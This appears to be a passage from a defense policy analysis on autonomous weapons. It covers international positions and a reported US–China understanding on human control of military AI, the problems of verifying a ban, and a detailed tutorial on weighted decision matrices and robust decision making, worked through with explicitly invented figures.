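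The United States argues that the existing laws of war are sufficient and prefers guidelines, but it supports parts of the process. In September its delegate praised the new definition and asked for more work on how existing law applies and on when countries should review modified weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply the law. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

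### What Trump and Xi were said to have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." SI, or "super intelligence," is the administration's term for AI. In the same interview Bessent described the limit as applying to "major military actions," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

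VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried both versions. Neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

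Whether the understanding affects weapons like the Altius depends on whether its wording is "any" or "major". One munition that loses contact and attacks a radar is hardly a major military action, and an officer was involved in launching it. Under the narrower wording, both countries could field such weapons in large numbers and still comply. The exchange is a useful starting point for talks, but a staff should not treat it as a limit on what China will build.

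### Whether anyone could verify a ban

Inspectors cannot see a weapon's targeting mode from outside, whereas they can count missile silos. The same airframe, camera and computer can be used in a drone that waits for an operator and in one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Changing a target list from vehicles to people could take a few lines of code.

Inspecting a drone's code would show whether it is prohibited, but only for that drone on that day, and few governments would allow the inspection. Turkey has already stated on the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data.

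Some evidence is still available, such as the readable computers in Zaporizhzhia and the V2U drones found without any communication equipment. Heavy use is also harder to hide than a stockpile. If each illegal attack has a chance q of leaving readable evidence, the chance of at least one exposure in n attacks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attack has a 2 percent chance (q) of exposing the violation, 100 attacks would have about an 87 percent chance of exposing it. The formula assumes the attacks are independent, but if Russia encrypted every computer the same way, the evidence might be unreadable in all 100.

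Verification is mainly a problem for treaties. A ban in US law would not need foreign inspectors, because Congress and its auditors can demand the Pentagon's software and test records.

Supporters of a treaty reply that weapons bans have worked without full verification. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system. China and the United States were both working on lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes when governments adopted it, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. The Mine Ban Treaty relies mostly on self-reporting, and its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

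These precedents are encouraging but don't transfer easily to autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little by renouncing blinding lasers, since lasers that dazzle temporarily remain legal, but drones that resist jamming are in heavy demand. Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia gave notice that they were leaving it. The worst precedent is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which also lacked inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a large weapons program for almost two decades.

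### Whether rivals would follow

Fear of retaliation can make states obey a ban that inspectors cannot enforce. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas, and the main powers in Europe largely kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, partly because each side expected the other to retaliate with gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not respond in kind. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might likewise hold between equally matched states but fail to protect weaker ones.

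Reciprocity with Russia looks unlikely for now, because Russia has apparently begun using weapons that choose their own targets. China is harder to judge. Its defense ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India, but without a definition of control, that commitment may allow a wide range of autonomous weapons. Congress could make an American ban lapse if a rival fielded the prohibited weapon, but the trigger would need careful wording, since Russia may already have fielded such a weapon.

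A ban by the United States alone would probably not change what Russia does in Ukraine. Past unilateral bans have mostly influenced countries that were already sympathetic. After Congress halted exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, dozens of countries adopted similar limits. President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons helped produce the 1972 treaty banning them, but it didn't stop the Soviet program. An American ban could still affect whom the United States arms, and it would reassure allies whose laws or voters oppose these weapons.

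If the purpose of a ban is to prevent American mistakes, it matters less whether rivals adopt one too. A drone that attacks a farmer by mistake does the same harm whether or not Russia bans such drones. The military disadvantage of a ban does depend on rivals, though, because American infantry could face weapons that their own side had given up.

### The evidence on the five criteria

Banning autonomous weapons from targeting people would reduce the number of missions completed under jamming much less than requiring a person to choose every target. In the earlier invented example, with the link cut, 50 of 100 missions succeeded with bounded autonomy and 10 without it. If 20 of those 100 missions were against people on foot, with the same success rates, a ban would leave 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 successful missions. The loss would be larger in a war fought mostly by dispersed infantry.

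A ban should reduce unintended engagements by removing the weapons most likely to mistake civilians for fighters. The benefit shrinks if commanders shell the same position with artillery instead. A ban would not prevent a permitted weapon from hitting a tractor by mistake, or errors by operators who choose human targets themselves.

A ban would simplify accountability in one respect, because investigators would need to establish only that someone launched a prohibited weapon, without judging whether the decision was reasonable. That advantage depends on how the ban defines prohibited weapons. If the definition were based on what designers intended, a commander could claim that a drone was meant for vehicles and had hit a soldier by mistake.

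The ban would do little to delay the fielding of weapons aimed at equipment, unless it depended on what a weapon could do. In that case, developers might have to prove their software could not be set to attack people, which could delay semi-autonomous drones already in service. Ruling out a rate of one attack per 1,000 encounters with people would again take 2,995 trials without a failure, though most could be cheap recognition trials.

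A ban would deprive the US military of little at present, since the Pentagon has announced no offensive weapon that selects its own targets. The greater disadvantage would come later if the United States reversed the ban during a war and had to develop, test and train with these weapons while an enemy was already using them. Banning only their use would reduce that risk, but the Pentagon would then pay to develop and store weapons it had promised not to fire.

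## Scoring the options with a weighted matrix

The evidence on the five criteria comes in percentages, counts, months and dollars, but someone still has to recommend one policy. A company could compare most of its results by converting them to profit, but *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (2015) explains that defense earns no profit and that its outcomes are difficult, if not impossible, to express in money. Staffs instead use a decision matrix, a table that scores options against weighted criteria and gives each option a total.

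There are two common ways to fill in the table. Army staffs often rank the options from best to worst on each criterion. Decision analysts convert each measurement to a scale from 0 to 100, which preserves how far apart the options are. In the example below, both methods put the options in the same order, but they differ greatly in how close they make the options look.

### An example with invented figures

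All the figures in this example are invented. For brevity, the example compares four policies and leaves out two, loosening the review and prohibiting some weapons. A real staff would score those two as well, and could also combine options.

| Criterion | Weight | Present rules | Human choice | Bounded autonomy | Stronger testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammed missions completed | 0.35 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
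| Unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties | 0.30 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability (1 to 5) | 0.15 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Months to field | 0.10 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
| Added cost | 0.10 | $0 | $30 million | $45 million | $105 million |

"Human choice" means requiring a person to choose every target. A sortie is the launch of one weapon, and added cost is spending beyond what the current rules require. The weights add up to 1.

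Nobody can measure accountability as a percentage of engagements before a weapon exists, so the example uses five levels. A staff has to describe each level before anyone assigns a score, because otherwise one expert's 3 could be another's 4. Level 5 might mean that records name the person who chose the target and show what that person saw. Level 4 might mean that records name the officer who approved the launch and usually explain why the weapon attacked what it did. At level 3, records would name the officer but often leave the attack unexplained.

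### The Army's rank matrix

The U.S. Army's 2014 manual, since replaced, gives the steps in a 2016 revision.

1. Rank the options on each criterion, with 1 for the best.
2. Multiply each rank by the weight of the criterion.
3. Add up the results for each option. The lowest total is the preferred one.

The present rules and stronger testing both have a 50 percent completion rate for jammed missions, so they share second and third place and each gets the average rank, 2.5. Averaging tied ranks keeps the total for every criterion at 10, and no option gains an unfair advantage from a tie.

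In the next table each cell shows the rank, followed by the rank times the weight in parentheses, as the Army writes it:

| Criterion (weight) | Present rules | Human choice | Bounded autonomy | Stronger testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions (0.35) | 2.5 (0.875) | 4 (1.40) | 1 (0.35) | 2.5 (0.875) |
| Unintended engagements (0.30) | 4 (1.20) | 1 (0.30) | 3 (0.90) | 2 (0.60) |
| Accountability (0.15) | 3.5 (0.525) | 1 (0.15) | 3.5 (0.525) | 2 (0.30) |
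| Time (0.10) | 1.5 (0.15) | 1.5 (0.15) | 3 (0.30) | 4 (0.40) |
| Cost (0.10) | 1 (0.10) | 2 (0.20) | 3 (0.30) | 4 (0.40) |
| **Total** | 12.5 (2.85) | 9.5 (2.20) | 13.5 (2.375) | 14.5 (2.575) |

Human choice comes first with 2.20, then bounded autonomy with 2.375, stronger testing with 2.575 and the present rules with 2.85.

Army staffs also compare the unweighted totals, which shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. Human choice ranks first either way, but the present rules rise from last place to second without weights because they score well on time and cost, which together make up only a fifth of the weight.

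The most important criterion should get the largest weight, because the weight multiplies the penalty for ranking badly on it. The most common mistake with this method is to reverse the weights. Because 1 is the best rank, some people assume that the most important criterion should get the smallest multiplier. Schropfer, an Army captain writing in the Army Chemical Review (2016), gives a small example in which plan A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and plan B ranks first on the other. Doubling the ranks on the important criterion gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 5, so A wins with the lower total. Doubling the ranks on the minor criterion reverses the totals, and B wins.

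### What ranks leave out

Ranks show the order of the options but not the distance between them. Bounded autonomy is $15 million more expensive than human choice, and stronger testing is $60 million more expensive than bounded autonomy, but each gap counts as one place and lowers the more expensive option's score by 0.10.

The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, warns about this problem. If one plan uses a gallon less fuel and the other loses one fewer soldier, ranking counts the two differences equally. Weights reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the staff must choose a weight for casualties without knowing whether one place in the ranking represents one soldier or a hundred.

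Ranking has another weakness, which is that adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. This matters here because the example leaves out two policies. Suppose a staff adds a loosened review that completes 55 percent of jammed missions, with 9 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties, accountability at level 2, 8 months to field and no added cost. Human choice drops from fourth to fifth on missions, which adds 0.35 to its total, and one place on both time and cost, which adds another 0.20, for a total of 2.75. Bounded autonomy drops a place only on time and cost, so it now wins with a lower total of 2.575. Neither policy has changed, and the loosened review finishes fourth of five. Someone who wanted bounded autonomy to win could therefore get that result by adding an option that had no chance of winning.

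### Converting every measure to a common scale

The alternative is to turn each measurement into a value from 0 to 100. The staff first fixes a range for each criterion, from the worst level it wants to consider to the best. The value of a measurement x is then its position within the range:

value = 100 × (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The formula works whether higher or lower values are better. Bounded autonomy's 6 unintended engagements, on a range from 8 (worst) to 3 (best), score 100 × (6 − 8) / (3 − 8) = 40. Its 16 months, on a range from 32 (worst) to 12 (best), score 100 × (16 − 32) / (12 − 32) = 80.

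An option's total is the sum of its values, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion. Decision analysts call this the additive value model, and Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe it as the most commonly used model of its kind:

total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅, where the weights w add up to 1

The next table shows each value, with the points it contributes to the total in parentheses:

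| Criterion (range, weight) | Present rules | Human choice | Bounded autonomy | Stronger testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions (30 to 70%, 0.35) | 50 (17.5) | 0 (0) | 100 (35) | 50 (17.5) |
| Unintended engagements (8 to 3, 0.30) | 0 (0) | 100 (30) | 40 (12) | 80 (24) |
| Accountability (3 to 5, 0.15) | 0 (0) | 100 (15) | 0 (0) | 50 (7.5) |
| Time (32 to 12 months, 0.10) | 100 (10) | 100 (10) | 80 (8) | 40 (4) |
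| Cost ($150 million to $0, 0.10) | 100 (10) | 80 (8) | 70 (7) | 30 (3) |
| **Total** | 37.5 | 63 | 62 | 56 |

This time, the option with the highest total ranks first. A score of 0 is the bottom of the range, so human choice scores 0 on missions even though it completes 30 percent of them.

The value scales put the options in the same order as the rank matrix, but the gaps between them are different. The rank totals were spread fairly evenly, with gaps of 0.175, 0.2 and 0.275 from first place to last, so a decision-maker would see a clear winner. On the value scales, human choice and bounded autonomy are one point apart out of 100, stronger testing is a few points behind, and the present rules are far behind all three.

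Human choice leads bounded autonomy by one point in the table. Bounded autonomy scores 35 points more on missions, while human choice scores 18 more on unintended engagements, 15 more on accountability, 2 more on time and 1 more on cost, or 36 in total. The choice between them therefore depends almost entirely on how the decision-maker weighs completed missions against fewer unintended engagements and clearer accountability.

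The formula assumes that equal steps along a range are equally valuable, which the staff should check. A decision-maker might think that cutting unintended engagements from 8 to 6 matters more than cutting them from 5 to 3, because the first cut makes the weapon tolerable to allies. The value of 6 engagements would then be higher than 40. If it were 45, bounded autonomy would move ahead with a total of 63.5.

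The Army guide describes a similar technique, called relative value, which gives 0 to the worst option on each criterion and 100 to the best. It is a clear improvement on ranks, but its ranges depend on which options the staff compares. The slowest option in the example takes 24 months, so the time range would run from 24 to 12 instead of 32 to 12, and the cost range would stop at $105 million. With the weights unchanged, human choice would lead bounded autonomy by nearly 3 points instead of 1, only because smaller differences in time and cost would span the full scale. Fixed ranges avoid this, and they let a staff add a policy later without rescoring the others.

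### Comparing criteria in pairs

Both methods need weights, and pairwise comparison is a common way to get them. The decision-maker compares two criteria at a time and says which matters more, which is easier than judging all five at once. Five criteria make ten pairs. Suppose missions win all four of their comparisons, unintended engagements win three, accountability wins two, and time and cost tie with each other and lose the rest. Counting a tie as half a win gives scores of 4, 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the ten pairs gives weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05.

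Counting wins shows only the order of the criteria. Accountability gets half the weight of missions whether the decision-maker hesitated over that pair or found the choice obvious. A criterion that loses every comparison gets no weight, even though the staff had a reason to include it.

The analytic hierarchy process, which the American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, deals with this by having people rate how strongly one criterion outweighs another, usually on a scale from 1 to 9. *How to Make a Decision Scientifically The Analytic Hierarchy Process* sets out the steps. The analyst arranges the goal, the criteria and the options in levels, and then people compare the elements of each level in pairs. Comparing five criteria this way takes ten comparisons, which is more than the method strictly needs, so the answers can also reveal contradictions. Someone who says that missions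 matter twice as much as unintended engagements, and unintended engagements twice as much as accountability, should say that missions matter four times as much as accountability. If they say instead that missions and accountability matter about the same, the analyst has to ask again.

The Army has used the analytic hierarchy process to judge how much new equipment programs add to its capabilities. McQuail (2013) identified several problems with the process in *Evaluating the analytic hierarchy process and recommended modifications for its use*. The best-known general objection is that, in the original form of the process, adding an option can reverse the order of the others, much as adding the loosened review did in the rank matrix.

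The wording of the question matters more than the method of counting. "Are completed missions more important than accountability?" has no clear answer, because it leaves out the number of missions and the amount of accountability being compared.

### Swing weights

A swing weight reflects how much it matters to move a criterion from its worst level to its best. To find one, an analyst asks the decision-maker to imagine a policy at the worst level of every criterion. It completes 30 percent of jammed missions, causes 8 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties, scores 3 on accountability, takes 32 months and costs an extra $150 million. The analyst then asks which criterion the decision-maker would raise to its best level if they could raise only one.

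If the answer is missions, the swing from 30 to 70 percent gets the largest weight. The analyst then asks which swing comes next and how much it is worth compared with the one before. If the decision-maker thinks that going from 8 engagements to 3 is worth six-sevenths as much as the swing in missions, the weights for engagements and missions are in the ratio 0.30 to 0.35.

Parnell and Trainor, who both taught systems engineering at West Point, write that weights based on importance alone have no mathematical definition. They found that students say they understand swing weights and then go back to judging importance by intuition. That mistake is easy to make with autonomous weapons, because almost everyone would agree that avoiding unintended engagements is more important than saving money. But if all the options caused between 3.0 and 3.1 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties, that criterion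 would hardly help anyone choose between them and should carry very little weight.

Swing weights also translate into prices that a decision-maker can check. In the example, the 5 engagements between worst and best are worth 30 points, so one engagement per 1,000 sorties is worth 6. The other prices follow in the same way:

- One percentage point of jammed missions completed is worth 35 / 40 = 0.875 points.
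- One level of accountability is worth 15 / 2 = 7.5 points.
- One month is worth 10 / 20 = 0.5 points.
- Every $15 million is worth 1 point.

Preventing one unintended engagement per 1,000 sorties is therefore worth about 69 completed missions per 1,000, a 12-month delay, or $90 million. These trade-offs are much easier to debate than a weight of 0.30. If the Secretary of War would not accept a year's delay to prevent one such engagement per 1,000 sorties, the weights are wrong, and the staff should find that out before presenting a total.

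### Weights from a group

Several people usually help set the weights. Parnell and Trainor describe a vote in which each person spreads 100 points over the criteria, based on each criterion's importance and range. Those whose votes differ most from the rest explain their reasons, and the group votes again until it agrees on how to rank the criteria. Everyone then votes once more, keeping to that ranking, and the analyst averages the results.

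Suppose a drone commander, a military lawyer and a test engineer do this. In the first round, the lawyer puts unintended engagements above missions, and the others don't. After discussion all three accept missions as the wider swing. Their final votes, in the order missions, unintended engagements, accountability, time and cost, might be:

| | Missions | Unintended engagements | Accountability | Time | Cost |
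|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 39 | 31 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 31 | 29 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Engineer | 35 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | 35 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

Here the averages match the example's weights, but they hide that the lawyer gives accountability twice as many points as the commander does. Parnell and Trainor advise recording any remaining disagreement and checking later whether it affects the choice. They say it often doesn't, but it might here because two policies are one point apart.

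Votes also leave no record of why people chose their numbers. To fix that, the two analysts developed a swing weight matrix, which sorts the criteria by importance and by the size of their range. The five criteria might go here:

| | High importance | Medium importance | Low importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wide range** | Missions (35) | | |
| **Medium range** | Unintended engagements (30) | Accountability (15) | Time (10), cost (10) |
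| **Narrow range** | | | |

A criterion must outweigh every criterion in the cells to its right, below it, or both. The rule doesn't rank a highly important criterion with a medium range against a moderately important one with a wide range, so people must still judge those cases. The matrix lets a senator or an inspector who dislikes a weight ask a specific question, such as why the staff put accountability in the middle column.

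The Army used this kind of matrix in the 2005 round of base closures, which had higher political stakes than most decisions. The round resulted from a 2001 law, and the Army had to evaluate about 100 installations with the same model. Three analysts with doctorates needed several hours to define what importance and range meant for a base. *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)* (Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell, 2006) describes the result. The independent commission that reviewed the closures accepted 95 percent of the Army's recommendations, and the Army expected them to save $1.5 billion a year.

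That is good evidence that a weighted matrix can survive public scrutiny, though not that the weights were right. Bases were also easier to score than autonomous weapons, because the law required certified data for every measure and an analyst can look up how much training land a base has. Analysts would have to estimate how often a weapon that has never seen combat will attack the wrong vehicle.

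### When a range changes

Suppose a new trial with heavier jamming shows that human choice completes only 10 percent of jammed missions instead of 30, and the other figures stay the same. This is a serious loss, since two-thirds of the jammed missions it used to complete now fail.

Human choice ranks last on missions whether it completes 30 percent of them or 10 percent, so its total in the rank matrix stays at 2.20 and it still wins. The total would be the same if it completed none.

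Because 10 percent is below the bottom of the range on the value scales, the staff has to widen the range to 10–70 percent. Human choice then scores 0, bounded autonomy scores 100, and the other two options each score 100 × (50 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 66.7.

Stopping there and keeping the weight at 0.35 is an easy mistake. The new trial would then not change the totals of the two leading options, human choice (63 points) and bounded autonomy (62 points), because they would still score 0 and 100.

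The weight has to change too, because it is the price of the whole swing and the swing is now 60 percentage points instead of 40. If each percentage point is worth as much as before, the weight becomes 0.35 × 60 / 40 = 0.525. The five weights now add up to 1.175, so the staff divides each total by 1.175 to return to a scale of 100:

| Option | Points before dividing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded autonomy | 52.5 + 12 + 0 + 8 + 7 = 79.5 | 67.7 |
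| Stronger testing | 35 + 24 + 7.5 + 4 + 3 = 73.5 | 62.6 |
| Human choice | 0 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 8 = 63 | 53.6 |
| Present rules | 35 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 10 = 55 | 46.8 |

Bounded autonomy now leads human choice by about 68 to 54, and stronger testing has moved into second place.

The staff can check this by keeping the old range and letting the value go below zero. Human choice then scores 100 × (10 − 30) / (70 − 30) = −50 on missions. That lowers its total by 17.5 points to 45.5, against 62 for bounded autonomy. Dividing the 16.5-point gap by 1.175 gives the same 14 points.

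Raising the weight in proportion to the range is right only if the decision-maker values each percentage point of mission success between 10 and 30 percent as highly as each point between 30 and 70. Some commanders would say the lower points matter more, because a weapon that fails nine times in ten is hardly worth carrying. The staff should ask the swing question again with the new range instead of scaling the old weight.

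### Getting scores from experts

In a real comparison, tests would supply some of the scores, and experts would estimate the rest. The same people should not set both the scores and the weights. Engineers and drone operators know more than the Secretary about how often a camera mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they have no special authority over how to weigh such a mistake against completed missions. Withholding the weights until they finish scoring also makes it harder for them to steer the total toward an option they prefer.

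The experts should write down their estimates separately before they talk, or they will tend to adopt the most senior person's numbers. They should score all the options on one criterion before moving to the next. Otherwise someone who likes a policy overall may give it good marks on everything.

Questions about frequency get better answers than questions about likelihood. "Out of 1,000 sorties, how many would attack something the commander didn't intend?" leaves less room for interpretation than "How likely is an error?" Analysts often ask for the lowest and highest plausible numbers before the best guess, because people who start with a single figure tend to give too narrow a range around it.

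It also helps to break rare events into parts that someone has observed. Few experts have an intuition for a rate of 6 in 1,000, but mapping specialists can count tractors, and test engineers can measure how often the software misidentifies them. The search-area formula then uses these figures to calculate the expected number of wrongful engagements per search. Its illustrative result for a 2 km by 2 km square was 0.016. If 375 of every 1,000 sorties lose their link and end in such a search, the expected number of wrongful engagements per 1,000 sorties is 375 × 0.016 = 6, the figure in the example.

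Suppose five experts estimate 3, 5, 6, 6 and 10 engagements for bounded autonomy. The average is 6, but before using it the staff should ask the experts who gave the lowest and highest estimates for their reasons. The expert who said 3 may have pictured a weapon that attacks only radars, and the one who said 10 a search near a village. They would then disagree about the mission, not the weapon, and a clearer description of the scenario would probably bring their estimates closer. If the estimates still differ widely, the staff should keep the range. Bounded autonomy would total 74 at 4 engagements and 50 at 8, so uncertainty in this one score could change the total by far more than the one-point gap between the leading options.

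Some experts also have a stake in the result. A company that makes the munition should supply its test data, but its employees should not score it. Where records exist, the staff can test the other experts with questions whose answers it already knows, such as the miss rate in an earlier trial, and rely less on those whose estimated ranges rarely contain the correct answer.

### Presenting the totals

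Army doctrine relies less on its matrix than many of the briefings that use one. The 2016 revision tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from a "quantitative analysis of subjective weights." It says the ranks may also be highly subjective, and that judgments about weights often change during close study, which can change the preferred option. A commander may accept the result or choose a different plan. The manual says comparing options criterion by criterion is probably more useful than comparing their totals.

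The warning applies at least as much to value scales. A total of 62 combines measured rates, expert guesses and one person's preferences without showing which is which, so it can be mistaken for a measurement. Decimals make that mistake more likely. If two options differ only in the decimals, the staff should report a tie.

The Army's staff guide recommends showing the raw figures next to the scores and reminding the commander how the staff defined each criterion. It calls the matrix a starting point for a conversation. For this decision, a staff could also mark each figure as measured, estimated or assumed. Every figure in the example would be marked as assumed.

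A briefing on the example should give the Secretary the trade-offs before the total scores. Compared with human choice, bounded autonomy completes 40 more of every 100 jammed missions. But it causes 3 more unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties, leaves weaker records of who was responsible, takes four months longer and costs $15 million more.

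## Checking whether the result holds

In the scored example, human choice leads bounded autonomy by 63 points to 62. Before anyone relies on that lead, the staff should run a sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs one at a time to see whether a different option wins.

### Changing the weight on jammed missions

The weight on jammed missions is the natural place to start, since it is the largest and comes from judgment. When the staff changes it, they have to scale the other four weights in proportion so that all five still add up to 1. In the example, the other four add up to 0.65, so if the weight on jammed missions becomes w, the staff multiplies each of the others by (1 − w) / 0.65.

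Human choice gets all 63 of its points from those four criteria, while bounded autonomy gets 27 from them and scores 100 on missions:

human choice = 63 × (1 − w) / 0.65

bounded autonomy = 100w + 27 × (1 − w) / 0.65

The two are equal when w is about 0.36. Rounded totals for other weights show how quickly the lead changes hands:

| Weight on jammed missions | Human choice | Bounded autonomy | Stronger testing | Present rules |
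|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73 | 56 | 57 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 68 | 59 | 56 | 37 |
| 0.35 | 63 | 62 | 56 | 38 |
| 0.40 | 58 | 65 | 56 | 38 |
| 0.45 | 53 | 68 | 55 | 39 |

The assumed weight of 0.35 came from the decision-maker's judgment that the swing in unintended engagements was worth six-sevenths as much as the swing in missions. If that judgment had been five-sixths, the two options would have tied. Nobody can reliably tell six-sevenths from five-sixths in a judgment like this, so the example gives no reason to prefer either option.

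The three people who voted on the weights would also have disagreed about which option wins, but averaging their weights hid this. Bounded autonomy wins by 66 to 59 with the commander's weights, and human choice wins by 67 to 58 with the lawyer's.

Stronger testing alone and the present rules never rank first, whatever the weight on missions. The staff should repeat this check for the other four weights.

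### Combining options

The Pentagon could add stronger testing to either bounded autonomy or human choice, but those two options conflict because they give opposite instructions to a weapon that has lost its link.

Suppose bounded autonomy with stronger testing completes 70 percent of jammed missions, causes 3 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties and reaches level 4 on accountability. It takes 32 months and costs an extra $150 million. The figure of 3 assumes that stronger testing halves unintended engagements under bounded autonomy, as it does under the present rules in the example. The time and cost are the worst in their ranges, so the combination scores 0 on both. Its total is 35 + 30 + 7.5 = 72.5.

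That is 9.5 points ahead of human choice, and the combination stays ahead unless the weight on missions falls below about 0.28. It also scores highest with the commander's weights (75 points) and the lawyer's (70). Adding the same testing to human choice would not close the gap. If the delays and costs add together, that package scores 50, and even eliminating every unintended engagement would raise its score only to 68.

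None of this proves that the combination is the right policy, because every figure in it is invented. The staff can at least work out how wrong each figure would have to be, on its own, before human choice drew level:

| Combination | Assumed | Ties with human choice at |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed missions completed | 70% | 59% |
| Unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties | 3 | 4.6 |
| Months to field | 32 | 51 |
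| Added cost | $150 million | About $290 million |

The engagement figure is the main concern because it depends on the tests actually being done. If the Pentagon paid for testing and waited for it, but the tests were too weak to reduce errors or improve the records, the combination would score 47, lower than any single option except the present rules. Weak tests are a realistic possibility because the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its staff. If the Pentagon fielded the weapon first and postponed the tests, it would have only bounded autonomy, which would score 62 at best.

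### Scenario analysis

A single completion rate for jammed missions combines very different conditions, such as intermittent and cut links. The mix of these conditions can change which option scores best and by how much. In scenario analysis, the staff therefore scores each option separately under each set of conditions.

Suppose that half of the jammed missions have an intermittent link and half have a link that is cut for good. Human choice completes 50 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, which averages to the example's 30 percent. Bounded autonomy, with or without stronger testing, completes 75 and 65 percent, which averages to 70. If the other four criteria keep their scores, the totals are:

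| | Link intermittent | Link cut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 80.5 | 45.5 | 63 |
| Bounded autonomy | 66.4 | 57.6 | 62 |
| Bounded autonomy with stronger testing | 76.9 | 68.1 | 72.5 |

Human choice does best when the link is intermittent, and the combination does best by a wide margin when the link is cut. Overall, the combination does best if at least 14 percent of jammed missions lose the link for good. Bounded autonomy alone would beat human choice only if at least 54 percent did. A real staff would also vary the error rates, because a weapon searches alone more often when the link is cut.

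With the link intact, a person chooses the target under all three policies, so errors and records should be about the same. Human choice then leads bounded autonomy by 3 points and the combination by 18, because it is cheaper and faster to field. This lead matters less if intact links are rare. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Companies that work on military AI helped pay for the report, but the war in Ukraine supports much the same view.

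Three scenarios is a small number. Loeb (2005), a dissertation from the graduate school of RAND, a research institute that works largely for the Pentagon, criticized how planners bought precision-guided munitions. They predicted demand from a few specific scenarios and did not account for cost, so they could not readily see what they gave up by choosing one mix of weapons over another.

In a later RAND study, *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used a much larger set of scenarios to find which mix of air-launched munitions would hold up best in an unpredictable future. Their program generated many thousands of plausible 20-year series of military campaigns, and a fast model assigned weapons to targets in each. The mix that held up depended on the rules for restocking after each campaign as well as on the types of weapon, which a comparison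 of weapons alone would have missed. For loitering munitions, the speed of software updates could similarly matter as much as the rule on lost links. The study was a proof of concept and did not settle what the Pentagon should buy.

### Robust decision making

That study uses robust decision making, which looks for an option that does tolerably well across many futures, including ones whose probability nobody can agree on. A conventional analysis predicts the most likely future and looks for the best option in it. Robust decision making suits decisions about contested environments because nobody knows how well a future enemy will jam.

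Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019), in *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, recommended it to the US Air Force and described four steps:

1. Frame the decision, including the goals, the options and the uncertainties.
2. Run the options through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions in which each option fails.
4. Compare what the decision-maker gives up by choosing one option over another.

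The result is a set of curves or charts comparing the options with a baseline, rather than one best option. Air Force workshop participants warned that suitable models might not exist and that the service might not have enough trained staff. Leftwich and colleagues therefore suggested starting with a mostly qualitative study, which they thought could take 8 to 12 months.

The third step is useful even on a small scale. In the example, the combination loses to human choice when testing fails to reduce errors or when few links are cut for good. Each row below gives the share of jammed missions with a cut link that the combination needs to stay ahead:

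| Unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties, with the combination | Cut links needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 6 | 82% |

This is more useful to the Secretary than a total of 72.5 because it identifies two things the Pentagon can measure. Trials can estimate the error rate, and exercises under realistic jamming can show how often links fail permanently.

Analysts often measure robustness by regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best one in a given scenario. Across the two jammed scenarios, the maximum regret is 3.6 points for the combination, 14.1 for bounded autonomy alone and 22.6 for human choice. If the staff adds the scenario with an intact link, the combination's maximum regret rises to 18, and bounded autonomy alone then has the lowest maximum. Whoever chooses the scenarios can therefore change which option looks best, as can whoever chooses the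 weights.

An Australian study shows how much a single best guess can mislead. In *Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty*, Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah (2026) simulated the Royal Australian Navy's planned move from six diesel submarines to eight nuclear-powered ones, using strategies that set how many sailors and officers to recruit and how quickly to move them between jobs and ranks. Nobody knows how many crew members will quit over the coming decades, or exactly when each submarine will arrive.

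The team ran two searches for good strategies. The first used only the best estimate of each unknown and found 28 strategies. The second judged every candidate against 25 varied scenarios and found 29. The team then tested all 57 strategies in 20,000 scenarios, counting a strategy as robust if it kept an average of at least five submarines available in at least 80 percent of the scenarios. Only 6 of the 28 strategies from the first search passed, compared with all 29 from the second. The second search took about 225 hours of computing instead of 24, but the extra time is worthwhile for a decision that lasts decades.

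The simulation also showed where the best-guess strategies failed. When junior officers left at higher rates, 65 percent of the runs fell short, so the navy would know to watch that rate.

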